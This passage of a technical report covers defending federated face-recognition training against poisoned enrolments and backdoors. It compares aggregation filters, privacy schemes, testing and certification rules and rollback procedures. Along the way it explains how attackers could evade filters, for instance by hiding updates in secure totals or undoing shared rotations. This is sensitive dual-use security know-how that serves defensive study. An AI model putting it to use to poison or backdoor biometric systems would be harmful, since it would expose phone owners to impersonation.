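This gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on the type of attack. Suppose 17 of 20 models vote for the right answer and 3 for the same wrong one, a lead of 14. Each attacker can switch at most one vote, which reduces the lead by 2, so the right answer still wins with six attackers. With seven, the vote could be tied.

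Grouping clients at random can leave a group with too little variety in its data. CARVY-FL estimates what kind of data each client holds from its first update, then puts clients with different kinds in the same group. Nakada and colleagues tested it on images of digits and clothing, with 100 clients and two classes per client. In the digit test with 50 images per client, CARVY-FL guaranteed more than 80% accuracy with up to five malicious clients, while random grouping did so with up to two. With ten or more malicious clients in different groups, half the models could be corrupt, and CARVY-FL sometimes did worse than random grouping.

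The vote needs a fixed list of answers, but a phone could instead have each extractor vote to accept or reject a face. Each extractor would need its own template and threshold. If the phone had 20 extractors and required 11 to accept, an attacker who had corrupted five would still need six clean ones to accept the wrong face. None of the studies discussed here tested this scheme, which would take about 20 times the computation and storage of one extractor. Each extractor would also learn from only a twentieth of the users.

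Using three extractors and requiring two to accept would be more practical, but two attackers in different groups could then defeat the vote. CARVY-FL's grouping would also be hard to copy, because every owner is a different class. It might lead the server to sort people by skin colour or age, inferred from supposedly private updates, a problem that random groups avoid.

### Choosing a rule

Clipping long updates and capping or ignoring the image counts that phones report are suitable measures for almost any system. Which further filters to use depends on who takes part, how many attackers there might be and what reference pictures the developer has. Most of the evidence comes from tasks other than face recognition, so the suggestions below are inferences from the rules and tests above.

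| Situation | Starting point | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| A few vetted organisations with pictures of many people | Median or trimmed mean | An organisation with unusual users may lose its influence |
| Many phones with one owner each, few attackers expected | Clipping alone | Enough fake phones can still add up |
| Phones with one owner each, fake phones the main concern | Clipping and a similarity check like FoolsGold's | It misses lone attackers and may flag people with two phones |
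| Attackers could make up half of a round, good reference pictures available | FLTrust, after a trial on faces | Honest phones may get trust scores near zero |
| Attackers could make up half of a round, no good reference pictures | No federated training until the developer can verify phones | The extractor stops improving |

Filtering depends on the share of attackers in each round rather than in the whole system. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024) notes that most rules for robust aggregation assume attackers send fewer than half of the updates being combined. Suppose 20% of a very large number of phones are malicious. If the server picks 20 phones at random for each round, the chance that at least ten are malicious is about 0.26% per round, and the chance of this happening at least once in 200 rounds is about 40%. With 100 phones per round, the chance that attackers make up half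 of any round is negligible.

Some filters need much more computation as rounds grow. Krum, FoolsGold and FLAME compare every pair of updates, so a round with 100 phones takes 4,950 comparisons and one with 10,000 takes about 50 million. Clipping and FLTrust examine each update only once, so they scale better.

Before deploying a filter, the developer should run it on rounds without attackers and count how often it discards each phone's updates, because the overall discard rate doesn't show whether the same phones are excluded every time. If a filter discards a random 32% of honest phones each round, a phone that takes part in five rounds has only a 0.3% chance of never contributing. But the extractor never learns from almost a third of the users if the filter discards the same 32% every time.

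## Protecting shared templates while keeping poisoning visible

Most of the filters in the previous section work only if the server sees each phone's update. A FedFace server can also find duplicate enrolments by comparing class embeddings. But these updates and embeddings can reveal who the users are and roughly what they look like. Hiding them protects honest users but also removes evidence that could expose an attacker.

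### What class embeddings and updates reveal

Meng, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Federated Learning Face Recognition via Privacy-Agnostic Clusters*, tried two attacks on class embeddings. In the first, the attacker searches a large collection of labelled faces for those whose embeddings are nearest to a stolen class embedding, which finds the right person in the examples shown. In the second, a network turns class embeddings back into pictures, and the people in them are recognisable. The paper gives examples but no success rates, so it is unclear how often either attack works.

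An attacker can also use a class embedding without knowing whose it is. *Federated Learning of User Authentication Models* (Hosseini, Yun and colleagues, 2020) points out that someone who knows the embedding can slightly alter another picture until its embedding matches. A dishonest server could also train the shared extractor to map a picture of its choice to that embedding. Hiding class embeddings therefore prevents one kind of poisoning but makes others harder to see.

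Updates are harder to exploit. Kaga, Suzuki and Takahashi (2023), in *IPFed*, cite research suggesting that recovering pictures from the combined model is extremely difficult in practice, but they recommend hiding each phone's own update. An attacker may not need the pictures anyway. Suppose the extractor ends with a linear layer, and a phone takes one training step on a picture with embedding $f$ and class embedding $w$. Under FedFace's loss, the change to that layer points along

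$$w - (w \cdot f)\,f$$

If the picture's similarity to the class embedding is 0.85, this direction's similarity to the class embedding is √(1 − 0.85²) = 0.53, which would pass the threshold of 0.5 from the earlier examples. Several local steps would blur the result, while several different pictures of the owner would probably bring it closer to the class embedding. This calculation hasn't been tested as an attack, but it suggests that keeping the class embedding on the phone isn't enough to protect it if the server still receives each extractor separately.

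The finished extractor can also leak information about its training data. Models can memorise this data, as Xu (2023) notes, and an attacker may be able to tell whether particular data was in the training set.

### Secure aggregation

In secure aggregation, each pair of phones agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One phone adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it from its own, so the masks cancel when the server sums the updates. The table uses the three proposed changes from the first federated averaging example, with equal weights.

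| Phone | Update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.10 | +5 − 3 | 2.10 |
| B | −0.20 | −5 + 2 | −3.20 |
| C | +0.04 | +3 − 2 | 1.04 |
| Total | −0.06 | 0 | −0.06 |

Real systems do this for every number in the model and choose masks so that a single submission looks completely random. If a phone loses its connection, the other phones help the server remove that phone's leftover masks.

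The masks cancel exactly, so in principle only rounding should reduce accuracy. But in *Federated Learning Method for Preserving Privacy in Face Recognition System*, Solomon and Woubie (2024) found that federated models without a secure aggregator came closer to the accuracy of individually trained models than those with one. The difference may come from their implementation. In their design, a generative network on each device can also make synthetic faces to use as examples of other people. If one device's generator produced harmful examples, the server couldn't trace them to that device, because secure aggregation hides individual updates.

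Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server, so the server can't use the median, Krum, FoolsGold, FLTrust or FLAME. It also can't clip the updates, so each phone has to clip its own, and an attacker can skip that step. If phones weight their updates by image count before masking them, the server can't cap the counts either, so equal weights are safer.

The server can still measure the length of the total update. Suppose 99 honest phones send perpendicular updates of length 1, whose sum has a length of about 10. An attacker who enlarges an update 100 times raises the length of the total to about 100. The server would detect this, but it couldn't tell which phone was responsible and would have to discard the whole round. An update of length 5 raises the length of the total only to 11.1, which could easily pass as normal variation.

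Secure aggregation can't hide FedFace's class embeddings, because the server needs the separate vectors to push them apart. It also protects a phone's update only if enough of the other participants are genuine. A server that secretly runs 99 of the 100 phones can subtract their updates from the total to get the remaining phone's update.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy uses random noise to limit how much one person's data can change a result. A method $M$ satisfies it if, for any two datasets $X$ and $X'$ that differ in one person's data, and any set of results $T$,

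$$\Pr[M(X) \in T] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(X') \in T] + \delta$$

The number $\varepsilon$ is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means stronger privacy. The number $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure.

This formula shows why the protection conflicts with poison detection. If $T$ is the set of results that would make a server raise an alarm, the chance of detecting one person's false data is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the false alarm rate, plus $\delta$. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and a false alarm rate of 1%, no test of the protected result can detect the false data more than about 2.7% of the time.

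The formula limits the damage in the same way. If $T$ is the set of extractors with a working backdoor, one attacker can multiply the chance of ending up with such an extractor by at most 2.7, plus $\delta$. But ten fake phones can multiply it by up to $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and the $\delta$ term grows too. The limit also applies only if the noise covers everything the attacker sends. An attacker can leave out noise that its own phone is supposed to add, but if the server adds the noise instead, the server sees the unprotected data first.

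#### PrivacyFace

PrivacyFace, designed by Meng and colleagues, is for clients that hold many people's faces. Each client looks for a large group of class embeddings that lie within about 74 degrees of one member of the group, averages them and adds noise. The other clients receive the noisy average and train their models to keep the embeddings of their own faces out of that region. The original class embeddings stay on the client that holds them.

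The team simulated four clients with 7,000 people each. The table shows true accept rates at a false accept rate of 0.01%.

| What clients share besides the extractor | IJB-B | IJB-C |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58.6% | 61.0% |
| One noisy group average each (PrivacyFace) | 68.3% | 71.2% |
| The same averages without noise | 68.6% | 71.7% |
| Every class embedding, with noise | 34.6% | 35.8% |
| All pictures, trained in one place | 71.3% | 79.7% |

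The noise reduces accuracy very little when it covers a large group, but adding it to every class embedding gives worse accuracy than sharing nothing. With a different training loss, PrivacyFace's gain over sharing nothing was smaller, at about 3.5 percentage points.

PrivacyFace would not work for phones with one owner each. The noise it adds is inversely proportional to the size of the group, which has to contain at least 512 people. With the team's settings and 512-number embeddings, the noise for a group of 512 has a typical length of about 0.4. For one person it would be about 200, which would leave nothing useful of an embedding whose length is 1.

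The privacy guarantee is also limited to the group averages. It doesn't cover the extractors, which clients send without noise. Each round uses a privacy budget of 1, so ten rounds use 10. Meng and colleagues call this low, but at 10 the formula allows replacing one person to change the probability of an output by a factor of about 22,000. Their proof assumes that replacing one person changes only one member of the group. In the algorithm, it could also change which group is the largest, and the proof doesn't cover that.

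One false identity in a group of 512 moves the average by at most 0.004, about a hundredth of the length of the noise. The other clients and the server can't detect a change that small, so each organisation has to check its own enrolments. A malicious client can also send any vector in place of its average, and the other clients will then train their models to place faces away from that vector.

#### DP-FedFace and training on public faces

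DP-FedFace (2024) applies differential privacy to phones with one owner each. According to Muhammed and colleagues' review, it removes the coarse patterns of light and dark that matter most to a human viewer, then adds noise to the finer detail. The system learns how to divide the privacy budget. The review reports that attackers could not reconstruct faces from the uploaded class embeddings, but gives no accuracy figures.

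Preventing reconstruction may not prevent identification. If two protected class embeddings of one person still lie close together, the server can find duplicate enrolments, but somebody with a photo of that person might also be able to match it to an embedding. If the embeddings don't lie close together, finding duplicates and identifying the person both become harder.

Differential privacy can also reduce accuracy more for some demographic groups than for others, as it did in a 2025 face recognition study described by Muhammed and colleagues. A strict server filter might discard updates from the same people, though the two need to be tested together.

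Training first on public data can recover much of the accuracy lost to differential privacy. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Protecting trained models in privacy preserving federated learning* (2024), a British government publication, reports that language models trained this way came close to the accuracy of models without differential privacy, and that the approach should also suit image recognition. Federated face recognition designs usually start from a public feature extractor already. However, differential privacy applied in later training does not protect the people pictured in the public data.

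### Random codes in place of class embeddings

In FedUA, designed by Hosseini and colleagues, each phone uses a secret random string of bits instead of a real class embedding, and trains the shared network to produce that string from its owner's data. The server doesn't need to push identities apart, because long random strings are almost certain to be far apart already. With 512 bits and 1,000 users, the closest two strings typically differed in 202 places, which corresponds to an angle of about 78 degrees. With 5,000 users, they differed in 196.

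This removes the second route of attack on FedFace, in which one phone's class embedding moves another person's. A server that doesn't know a user's code also can't train the network to produce that code from a picture of its choice. But once training succeeds, anyone with the network and a good photo of the user can compute approximately the same code.

Random codes hide duplicate enrolments from the server. If one person enrols on two phones, the phones choose unrelated codes and train the network towards contradictory outputs for the same face. The server can't warn either phone, and it can't detect one attacker enrolling the same face on 50 fake phones.

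Hosseini and colleagues tested FedUA on voices, not faces. With 512 bits and a threshold that accepted 80% of genuine attempts, it wrongly accepted 0.16% of attempts by new speakers. That rate is 80 times Android's limit for face unlocking. Kaga and colleagues argue that random codes also reduce accuracy because they ignore natural similarities between people.

FedUA sets each user's threshold from a few samples collected after training, so that it accepts a chosen share of them. An attacker who adds a sample from the wrong person could loosen the threshold on that user's phone, even if the shared network is clean. An app could reduce this risk by capping every phone's threshold.

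### Hiding vectors but keeping their distances

IPFed, by Kaga and colleagues, is the most direct attempt to hide class embeddings while keeping them useful to the server. In each round, a second server sends every phone the same secret rotation. Each phone rotates its class embedding and uploads it to the main server, which pushes close embeddings apart. The phone then reverses the rotation on the result.

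Rotating the vectors doesn't change the distances between them, so the main server can run the same spreadout step as in FedFace and still detect when two phones have enrolled nearly the same face. It can't directly compare the rotated vectors with ordinary photos.

Kaga and colleagues simulated 1,000 phones. On IJB-A, at a false accept rate of 0.1%, the true accept rate was 75.7% with IPFed, 74.8% with FedFace and 74.2% with the starting extractor. Keeping every class embedding fixed on its phone gave 72.7%. IPFed and FedFace are mathematically equivalent, so the gap probably comes from variation between runs. With 50 or 100 phones, IPFed did slightly worse than the starting extractor.

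The rotation needs about 1 megabyte of storage for 512-number embeddings, and the phone applies it only once in each direction per round. That should take little computation compared with training, but the team did not measure the added computation or resistance to attack.

IPFed's main weakness is that every phone receives the same rotation. The privacy analysis assumes that an attacker sees data from only one of the three parties: a phone, the main server or the second server. But the main server's operator could enrol a phone of its own, learn the rotation and undo it for everyone. Even without a phone, the operator could calculate the rotation if it knew the true embeddings of 512 suitable users and could tell which rotated vectors were theirs. The distances between users might help it make those matches.

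IPFed works best alongside secure aggregation, which would hide the individual extractors from the server. The server could then check for duplicate faces but not for unusual updates.

### Revocable templates

Random transformations can also protect the template that a phone uses for unlocking. The phone stores a transformed template and keeps the key separately. If someone steals the template, the owner can delete it and make a new one with a different key, which matters because people can't change their faces as they would a password. If the transformation is a rotation, similarity scores stay the same and so does accuracy, but someone who steals both the template and the key can undo the rotation.

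If all users share a key, the server can find duplicate templates of the same person, but a leak of that key exposes every template. Giving each user a different key prevents the server from finding duplicates, because two templates of the same person look unrelated.

Revoking a template doesn't correct a false enrolment if the phone makes the new template from the same pictures. It also doesn't remove anything the shared extractor learned from them.

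### Splitting pictures into secret shares

*VOIDFace* (Muhammed, Medvedev and Gonçalves, 2025) protects stored training pictures instead of updates, and is for institutions, not phones. A trusted third party cuts out each person's eyes, eyebrows, nose and mouth, deletes the full picture, and combines each of the six pieces with the same random image. It keeps the random image, and the institutions store the six results, which look like noise.

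Six separate workstations each rebuild one piece for training, and another network combines what they learn. If a user withdraws consent, the third party deletes the random image. The institutions can then no longer use that person's stored pieces, but the deletion doesn't undo earlier training.

An attack designed to recover training faces from the finished model succeeded 12.1% of the time against VOIDFace and 82.4% of the time against an ordinary recogniser. Muhammed and colleagues report competitive recognition accuracy on three standard tests, but the system uses only frontal faces.

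Using one random image for all six pieces is a weakness. For two pieces $P_1$ and $P_2$ and the random image $A$, the stored shares are $P_1 \oplus A$ and $P_2 \oplus A$, where $\oplus$ compares the pictures bit by bit. Combining the shares gives

$$(P_1 \oplus A) \oplus (P_2 \oplus A) = P_1 \oplus P_2$$

Because the random image cancels out, two institutions that work together learn how one facial feature differs from another, which could reveal a good deal about both. A separate random image for each piece would prevent this.

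VOIDFace also limits who can detect a bad enrolment. Only the third party has access to the whole face, and only briefly. A workstation that receives just the nose has little chance of detecting that it belongs to the wrong person, so the third party has to run its checks before it deletes the picture.

### Detecting later changes

VOIDFace doesn't check whether someone has altered a stored share. *From Noise to Meaning* (Muhammed, Medvedev and Gonçalves, 2026) describes its successor, which adds two checks. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the data, should reveal any altered bit, and a hidden watermark should reveal larger changes, such as cropping. The system also hides each share inside an ordinary-looking picture, such as a landscape or an X-ray, so that a thief won't recognise it as encrypted data.

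| Change to a stored share | Detected |
|---|---|
| Replacing the share | 100% |
| Flipping 1% of bits at random | 99.97% |
| Cropping the border by 10% | 98.3% |
| JPEG compression | 95.2% |
| Changes designed to avoid detection | 94.5% |
| Blurring | 91.8% |

The false alarm rate was at most 0.15%. The headline figure of more than 99.9% applies only to the first two rows. The lower rates are puzzling, because blurring would normally alter the hidden data and a hash should detect practically any change to it. Anyone who adopts the scheme should find out what caused the misses.

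The checks took about 0.13 milliseconds per share on a desktop computer, and each share needs 54 extra bytes. The team plans a version for phones. Even if a phone were 50 times slower, checking a person's seven shares would take less than 50 milliseconds.

The checks that Muhammed and colleagues say prevent data poisoning can only detect changes made after registration. If someone registers a photo of the wrong person, the third party gives it a valid hash and watermark, and the system preserves it like any other photo. The institutions that verify shares may also hold the secret key used to compute the hashes. If so, a dishonest institution could alter a share and compute a new, valid hash. A digital signature would be safer, because the key that verifies a signature can't be used to create one.

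A federated face app could use the same idea for enrolment pictures stored on the phone. Protected hardware would sign each picture's hash after the picture passed the enrolment checks, and the app would verify the signature before every training round. This would stop an attacker from swapping pictures later and would add very little overhead.

### Checking updates that stay hidden

#### Proofs of size

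A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. A phone can use one to prove that the length of its hidden update does not exceed the clipping limit, and that it included this same update in the secure total. The server rejects phones without a valid proof, so it can enforce the limit without seeing any individual update.

A size proof doesn't show that the update's direction is harmless, so it misses the same attacks as ordinary clipping. A proof could also cover the update's similarity to a public reference direction, as FLTrust requires, but an attacker would know the reference and could adjust the update to match it. Krum and FoolsGold are harder to support because they compare private updates from several phones.

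The amount of computation and data the proof requires depends on the size of the extractor. A simple design seals every number in the update separately. At 32 bytes per sealed number, a million-parameter extractor would need 32 megabytes of sealed values for a 4-megabyte update. More compact designs seal the whole update at once, but the phone still has to process every number. Timings from a small model or a desktop computer could be misleading, so a developer should time the proof with the full extractor on the slowest phone the app supports.

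In principle, a phone could prove that it had run the correct training program on a particular set of pictures. This would take far more computation than a size proof because it would have to cover every calculation in training. It would prevent most model poisoning, but the proof would still be valid if the pictures showed the wrong person.

#### Aggregation in small groups

The server can also divide the phones in a round into groups and use secure aggregation within each group. It then sees one total per group and can apply the median or another filter to the totals. Smaller groups reveal more about each individual, but larger groups are more likely to contain an attacker. This table shows the average share of groups with at least one attacker when the server divides 100 phones at random.

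| Phones per group | With 5 attackers | With 10 attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 19% |
| 5 | 23% | 42% |
| 10 | 42% | 67% |
| 20 | 68% | 90% |

Most filters need a majority of clean totals. With ten attackers, groups of five would usually leave one and groups of ten usually wouldn't.

Averaging updates in groups could help with unusual honest owners, whose updates many filters handle poorly. Suppose honest updates have length 1 and a similarity of only 0.09 to each other, because each phone trains on a different face. The averages of two groups of ten would have a similarity of about 0.5, since the personal differences partly cancel out, and this would make it easier to define what is normal. But a lone attacker's update would also shrink to a tenth of its size within the group's average, and if the server discards a group, it loses up to nine honest phones' contributions.

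The voting scheme in CARVY-FL suits this approach because each group trains its own model. The server needs only the group totals, so secure aggregation wouldn't weaken the guarantee. The server would have to form the groups at random, since CARVY-FL's own grouping method relies on individual updates, which secure aggregation hides.

#### Secure hardware

A protected area of the server's processor can receive encrypted updates, run any filter on them and release only the average. Before sending an update, each phone checks a signed statement of which program is running there. The server's operator sees no individual update or class embedding, but the protected program can compare them all. This preserves more evidence of poisoning than the other methods, but everyone has to trust the hardware's manufacturer and the program. Flaws in such hardware can leak data, and filters that compare every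 pair of phones need a lot of protected memory.

The program should not tell phones whether it has found a duplicate. Otherwise, someone could enrol a stranger's photo and learn from the answer whether that stranger uses the app.

Secure hardware on the phone can sign a statement that the approved program did the training. The ARM prototype described earlier might help with this, but its developers didn't test it on face recognition training.

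#### The link to a real owner

None of these methods can prove that an enrolment picture shows the phone's rightful owner. A size proof describes numbers, a hash shows that data hasn't changed, and a signed camera frame shows which camera took it. All three can be valid even when the picture is a photo of a photo or shows a colluding owner in disguise. Evidence linking the face to the owner has to come from outside the system, such as from the document comparison described earlier.

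### What each protection leaves open

In this table, an outsider steals data from one place or studies the released extractor. A curious server follows the rules but examines everything it receives. A malicious client can send anything, including false pictures. Many entries are inferences from the designs.

| Protection | An outsider can still | A curious server can still | A malicious client can still |
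|---|---|---|---|
| None (FedFace) | Identify people from stolen class embeddings | Do the same, and find duplicates | Enrol false faces and move other people's vectors |
| Secure aggregation | Study the released extractor | See the total, and any class embeddings sent separately | Hide a harmful update in the total |
| PrivacyFace | Study extractors that have no noise | Do the same for each client | Send a false group average or a harmful extractor |
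| DP-FedFace | Possibly match protected class embeddings | Do the same, and possibly find duplicates | Skip the noise or train on false pictures |
| Random codes | Estimate a user's code from a photo | Do the same, and study individual updates | Enrol one face on many phones unnoticed |
| IPFed | Learn how similar users are | Find duplicates, and undo the rotation if it controls one phone | Leak the rotation or send a false vector |
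| Revocable templates | Recover a template if the key leaks too | Compare users if they share a key | Protect a false template like a real one |
| VOIDFace | Learn differences between features from two stolen shares | See whole faces, if it acts as the third party | Register a false picture, or alter a share if it stores one |
| VOIDFace's successor | Do the same, if it can find the shares | Do the same, and forge hashes if it holds the key | Register a false picture |
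| Size proofs with secure aggregation | Study the released extractor | See the total | Send harmful updates within the limit |
| Small groups | Study the released extractor | See each group's total | Hide among the other phones in a group |
| Secure hardware at the server | Exploit a flaw in the hardware | Do the same | Evade the filter that the hardware runs |

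## Testing the system and recovering from a poisoned enrolment

The checks, filters and privacy protections described so far come from different systems, so their published results don't show how well they work together in one app. The developer has to test the complete system and attack it before release. Anyone judging a supplier's system can ask for the results of these tests.

### A test plan

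| Test | What to measure | Reason to hold back a release |
|---|---|---|
| Clean faces | Rejections of genuine users at the product's own threshold, by age, sex and skin tone | One group does worse than before by more than clean training runs normally vary |
| Strangers | False accepts, including those between people of the same group | The upper limit of the estimate is above the permitted rate |
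| Malicious phones | Attack success after training with a stated share of malicious phones | The attack works clearly better than on a clean extractor |
| Template drift | Movement from the original enrolment and false accepts after months of updates | Strangers match updated templates more often than fresh ones |
| New version | Individual decisions that differ from the current version's | The changes concentrate on a few people, one group or one object |

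To test the system against malicious phones, the developer needs to simulate the whole federated system, with one owner per phone and every defence switched on. An attack success rate of 2% means little unless the developer also reports the number of phones, the share that were malicious overall and in each round, the number of rounds, and whether the attackers knew the defences. The developer can start with one malicious phone and add more, up to the largest share that an attacker could plausibly register. The developer also needs a run with no malicious phones, because some patterns fool even clean extractors.

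Each training run counts as one test of the defences, however many times the tester then tries the trigger. If the attack fails in all of ten independent runs, it could still succeed in up to 26% of future runs, at 95% confidence. If it fails in all of 30 runs, that limit drops to about 10%.

To test for template drift, a developer can have volunteers record their unlocking pictures over several months. The developer then replays the pictures through the update rule, with and without a gradual poisoning attack, and measures how often strangers match the resulting template. Replaying the same pictures through different update rules also lets the developer compare the rules fairly. The volunteers should include people who grow beards or change their glasses.

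Average accuracy can hide important changes in a new extractor. Suppose a test has 20 genuine comparisons for each of 500 people. The new extractor rejects 20 that the old one accepted and accepts 20 that the old one rejected, so the overall accuracy stays the same. The new rejections are probably harmless if they are spread over 20 people, but if they all belong to one person, that person can no longer unlock the phone.

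Releasing the new version to a small share of phones first will expose many ordinary faults, but it is unlikely to expose a backdoor, because the attacker can wait to use it until the full release.

### Why clean accuracy cannot reveal a backdoor

Let $f$ be a clean extractor and $f^*$ a backdoored one that behaves identically on every picture without the trigger. For any two such pictures $a$ and $b$,

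$$\cos\left(f^*(a), f^*(b)\right) = \cos\left(f(a), f(b)\right)$$

Both extractors then give the same scores in a clean test, so adding more clean pictures doesn't help tell them apart. Real backdoors usually change normal scores a little, but the change can be too small to notice, as it was for MobileFaceNet on LFW.

The test pictures are also unlikely to contain the trigger by chance. If one person in 10,000 wears it, both people wear it in one pair in 100 million. A test with 150,000 pairs would contain 0.0015 such pairs on average.

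The tester therefore has to add possible triggers by putting the same glasses, hat or sticker on many faces, as in the server test suggested earlier. The tester should compare any resulting increase in similarity between strangers with the increase measured using a trusted extractor, such as the one used to start federated training.

Average similarity is more informative here than the number of false accepts. If the same sticker raises the average similarity between strangers from 0.02 to 0.30 on the new extractor but only to 0.05 on the trusted one, the tester should investigate, even if every pair still scores below a threshold of 0.5.

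### How many comparisons a false accept rate needs

If the true false accept rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no false accept in $n$ independent comparisons is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$$

This chance falls to 5% when $pn$ is about 3. If a test produces no false accepts, the 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore about $3/n$ (the rule of three). To support a rate below 1 in 50,000, Android's limit, a test needs about 150,000 comparisons with no false accepts. With one false accept, it needs about 237,000, and with two, about 315,000.

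A recogniser has to be much better than the limit to pass reliably. If its true rate is exactly 1 in 50,000, it has only a 5% chance of getting through 150,000 comparisons without a false accept, compared with 74% if its true rate is 1 in 500,000.

FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), the test rules of an industry body that certifies sign-in technology, gives 550 as the number of people needed to test an error rate of 1 in 50,000. They form 550 × 549 / 2 = 150,975 different pairs, but the pairs are not independent because each person appears in 549 of them. If one person's face is easily confused with others, many pairs can fail together.

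Suppose one person in 500 matches 0.75% of strangers, and nobody else causes any false accepts. The overall rate is about 1 in 33,000, which exceeds Android's limit. A test with 550 people would still record no false accepts about a third of the time, mostly because none of the easily confused people happened to take part. If the pairs were independent, the chance would be only about 1%.

Taking more pictures of fewer people makes the problem worse. Ten pictures each of 55 people give 148,500 comparisons between different people, but these come from only 1,485 different pairs of people. The tester would need 300,000 people to get 150,000 fully independent pairs.

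The FIDO Alliance deals with this by bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the test data. The laboratory draws a new group at random from the people it tested, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It then resamples their comparisons and recalculates the false accept rate. After at least 1,000 repeats, the upper limit of the results must fall below the permitted rate. If one person causes most of the false accepts, the results vary widely and the upper limit rises.

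Bootstrapping can't help if the test has no false accepts, because every resample will have none either. In that case, the laboratory applies the rule of three to the number of pairs, without correcting for pairs that share a person. A developer should therefore treat 550 people as a minimum.

The test also needs enough people in each demographic group. Fifty people form 1,225 pairs, so a test with no false accepts can support only a claim that the false accept rate is below 0.24%, which is more than 100 times Android's limit. Public photo collections can supply many more pairs, since 10,000 people form about 50 million. But their pictures differ from those a phone takes, so the developer also needs a smaller trial on real phones to check that the scores are similar.

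### What standards and certificates cover

#### International and European standards

The ISO/IEC 30107 series, the international standard for presentation attacks, describes nine points at which someone can attack a biometric system. Its part on testing, ISO/IEC 30107-3, covers only attacks at the capture device, such as holding a photo in front of the camera. It does not cover assessing the security of the whole system, according to IEC (2023).

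CEN/TS 18099, a European technical specification from November 2024, covers a second point of attack, injection. According to iTeh Standards' *Biometric data injection attack detection*, the specification applies to enrolment as well as later checks, so a laboratory could use it to test whether an attacker can inject a false enrolment. The specification doesn't test how that enrolment affects the template or the shared extractor.

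ISO listed an international version, ISO/IEC 25456, as a working draft in mid-2026, with much the same scope as the European specification. Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* reports that it will probably score attacks by their complexity. A separate ISO project on testing deepfake detection is at an earlier stage.

#### FIDO certification

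The FIDO Alliance runs one programme for biometric components, such as a phone's face unlock, and another for remote identity checks that compare a selfie with a document. For components, the two stricter error-rate levels require a laboratory test with at least 245 people and a false accept rate below 0.01%, which is five times Android's limit. The other two levels require 25 people and a rate below 1% in the laboratory, but the vendor must also submit its own evidence of meeting the 0.01% limit.

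One paragraph of the 2025 requirements assigns the 0.01% laboratory limit to different levels than the main table does. The table is almost certainly right, because 25 people form only 300 pairs, far too few to test for a rate that low.

If a product updates its templates, the laboratory first lets them adapt to the rightful users, then switches updating off before measuring errors. The test therefore doesn't cover gradual template poisoning. An optional demographic test requires a false rejection rate below 6% in each age, gender and skin tone group but doesn't compare false accepts, so an extractor that confuses strangers within one group could still pass.

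The 2025 rules for remote identity checks require the laboratory to review the vendor's documents on injection attacks, but not to carry out any attacks. Biometric Update's *FIDO testing experts address deepfake threat and biometrics certification changes* (2026) describes version 5.0 of the face verification requirements, which adds people to the stricter tests and lowers the permitted error rates. These changes bring the certification programme closer to US digital identity guidelines and don't concern poisoning.

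#### Android's classes

Android sets the same false-accept limit for all three of its biometric classes. The classes differ partly in the share of presentation attacks that may succeed, which is at most 7% overall for Class 3, 20% for Class 2 and 30% for Class 1.

In Android's test protocol, the tester deletes all existing enrolments, enrols the target's face afresh and attacks the system with copies of that face. The fresh enrolment removes any earlier poisoning, and the protocol excludes patterns designed to match many people. Android's biometric requirements include no test for poisoning through template updates or training. Testing at least ten people under the protocol with a 5% margin of error takes about 32 hours.

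#### The European deadline

Qualified trust service providers, companies the EU approves to provide electronic signatures and similar services, have until the end of 2026 to meet new testing rules. According to *QTSPs face end-2026 deadline for biometric attack testing under eIDAS* (Singal, 2026), the tests cover presentation attacks, injection attacks and matching accuracy. The deadline probably matters to a face app's developer only if such a provider uses the app to identify customers.

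None of these standards and programmes tests for poisoning through federated training or template updates. Their certificates can still be useful evidence about the camera, the liveness check and ordinary errors. But they apply only to the version the laboratory tested, and a federated app may install a new extractor every few weeks. A buyer should ask which version the certificate covers and what the supplier tests after each change.

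### Stopping updates and rolling back

When a developer discovers a false enrolment, the response depends on whether its pictures took part in federated training. If they didn't, the developer only has to stop that template's updates and re-enrol the user. If they did, recovery takes five steps:

1. Stop updates.
2. Roll back the shared extractor.
3. Exclude the suspect phones.
4. Retrain the extractor or apply federated unlearning.
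5. Re-enrol the affected users.

The server first pauses training and the release of new extractors. Phones also stop updating their templates, because a backdoored extractor could add the wrong person's face to them. The server should also stop deleting records automatically. An app that protects money should require a PIN or another check until the phones have a safe extractor again.

The server then returns to a version from before the first suspect phone took part. Suppose that phone joined in round 140 and the developer finds the problem after round 200. If the server saves a copy after every 20 rounds, the latest safe copy is from round 120, and the system loses 80 rounds of training. Accuracy tests can't reveal a backdoor, so the most recent version that passed them is not a safe choice.

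A developer who knows the trigger can narrow down when the attack began by testing the saved versions. The developer starts with the middle version, then searches the earlier half if the trigger works or the later half if it doesn't. Finding the first affected version among 200 takes about eight tests. Backdoors can fade and return, so testing several versions before that one is also worthwhile.

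Phones often refuse to install old software, since attackers could use a downgrade to restore a known flaw. The developer can release the old extractor under a new version number without disabling that protection. A phone that kept its template from the restored version can switch back at once, provided the template is genuine. Other phones need a new template.

### Excluding suspect phones

The same phones could poison the restored extractor unless the server excludes them. The server should revoke their permission to train and block the devices as well as the accounts, or the attacker could register again. It should also look for related fake phones, such as those that enrolled similar faces or share a hardware key.

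If the server has kept the individual updates, it can rebuild a suspicious round without one phone's update and test whether the trigger becomes weaker. A weaker trigger is evidence against that phone. This won't work well if ten fake phones each contributed a small part of the backdoor, because leaving out any one update makes little difference. In that case, the server can leave out the updates from whole groups of phones at a time.

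Some of the suspected users will be honest, so the developer can let all their phones keep using the restored extractor but exclude them from training it until it has stronger evidence.

### Retraining or unlearning

The most reliable repair is to resume training from the safe version without the suspect phones, because the new extractor then never learns from their pictures. But the honest phones have to repeat the lost rounds, and some will have left the system or deleted their pictures.

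Subtracting a malicious phone's old updates from the current extractor is quicker, but it is exact only for the latest round. If the attack came earlier, honest phones have since trained on a model that contained the malicious change, and subtraction doesn't remove its effect on their updates.

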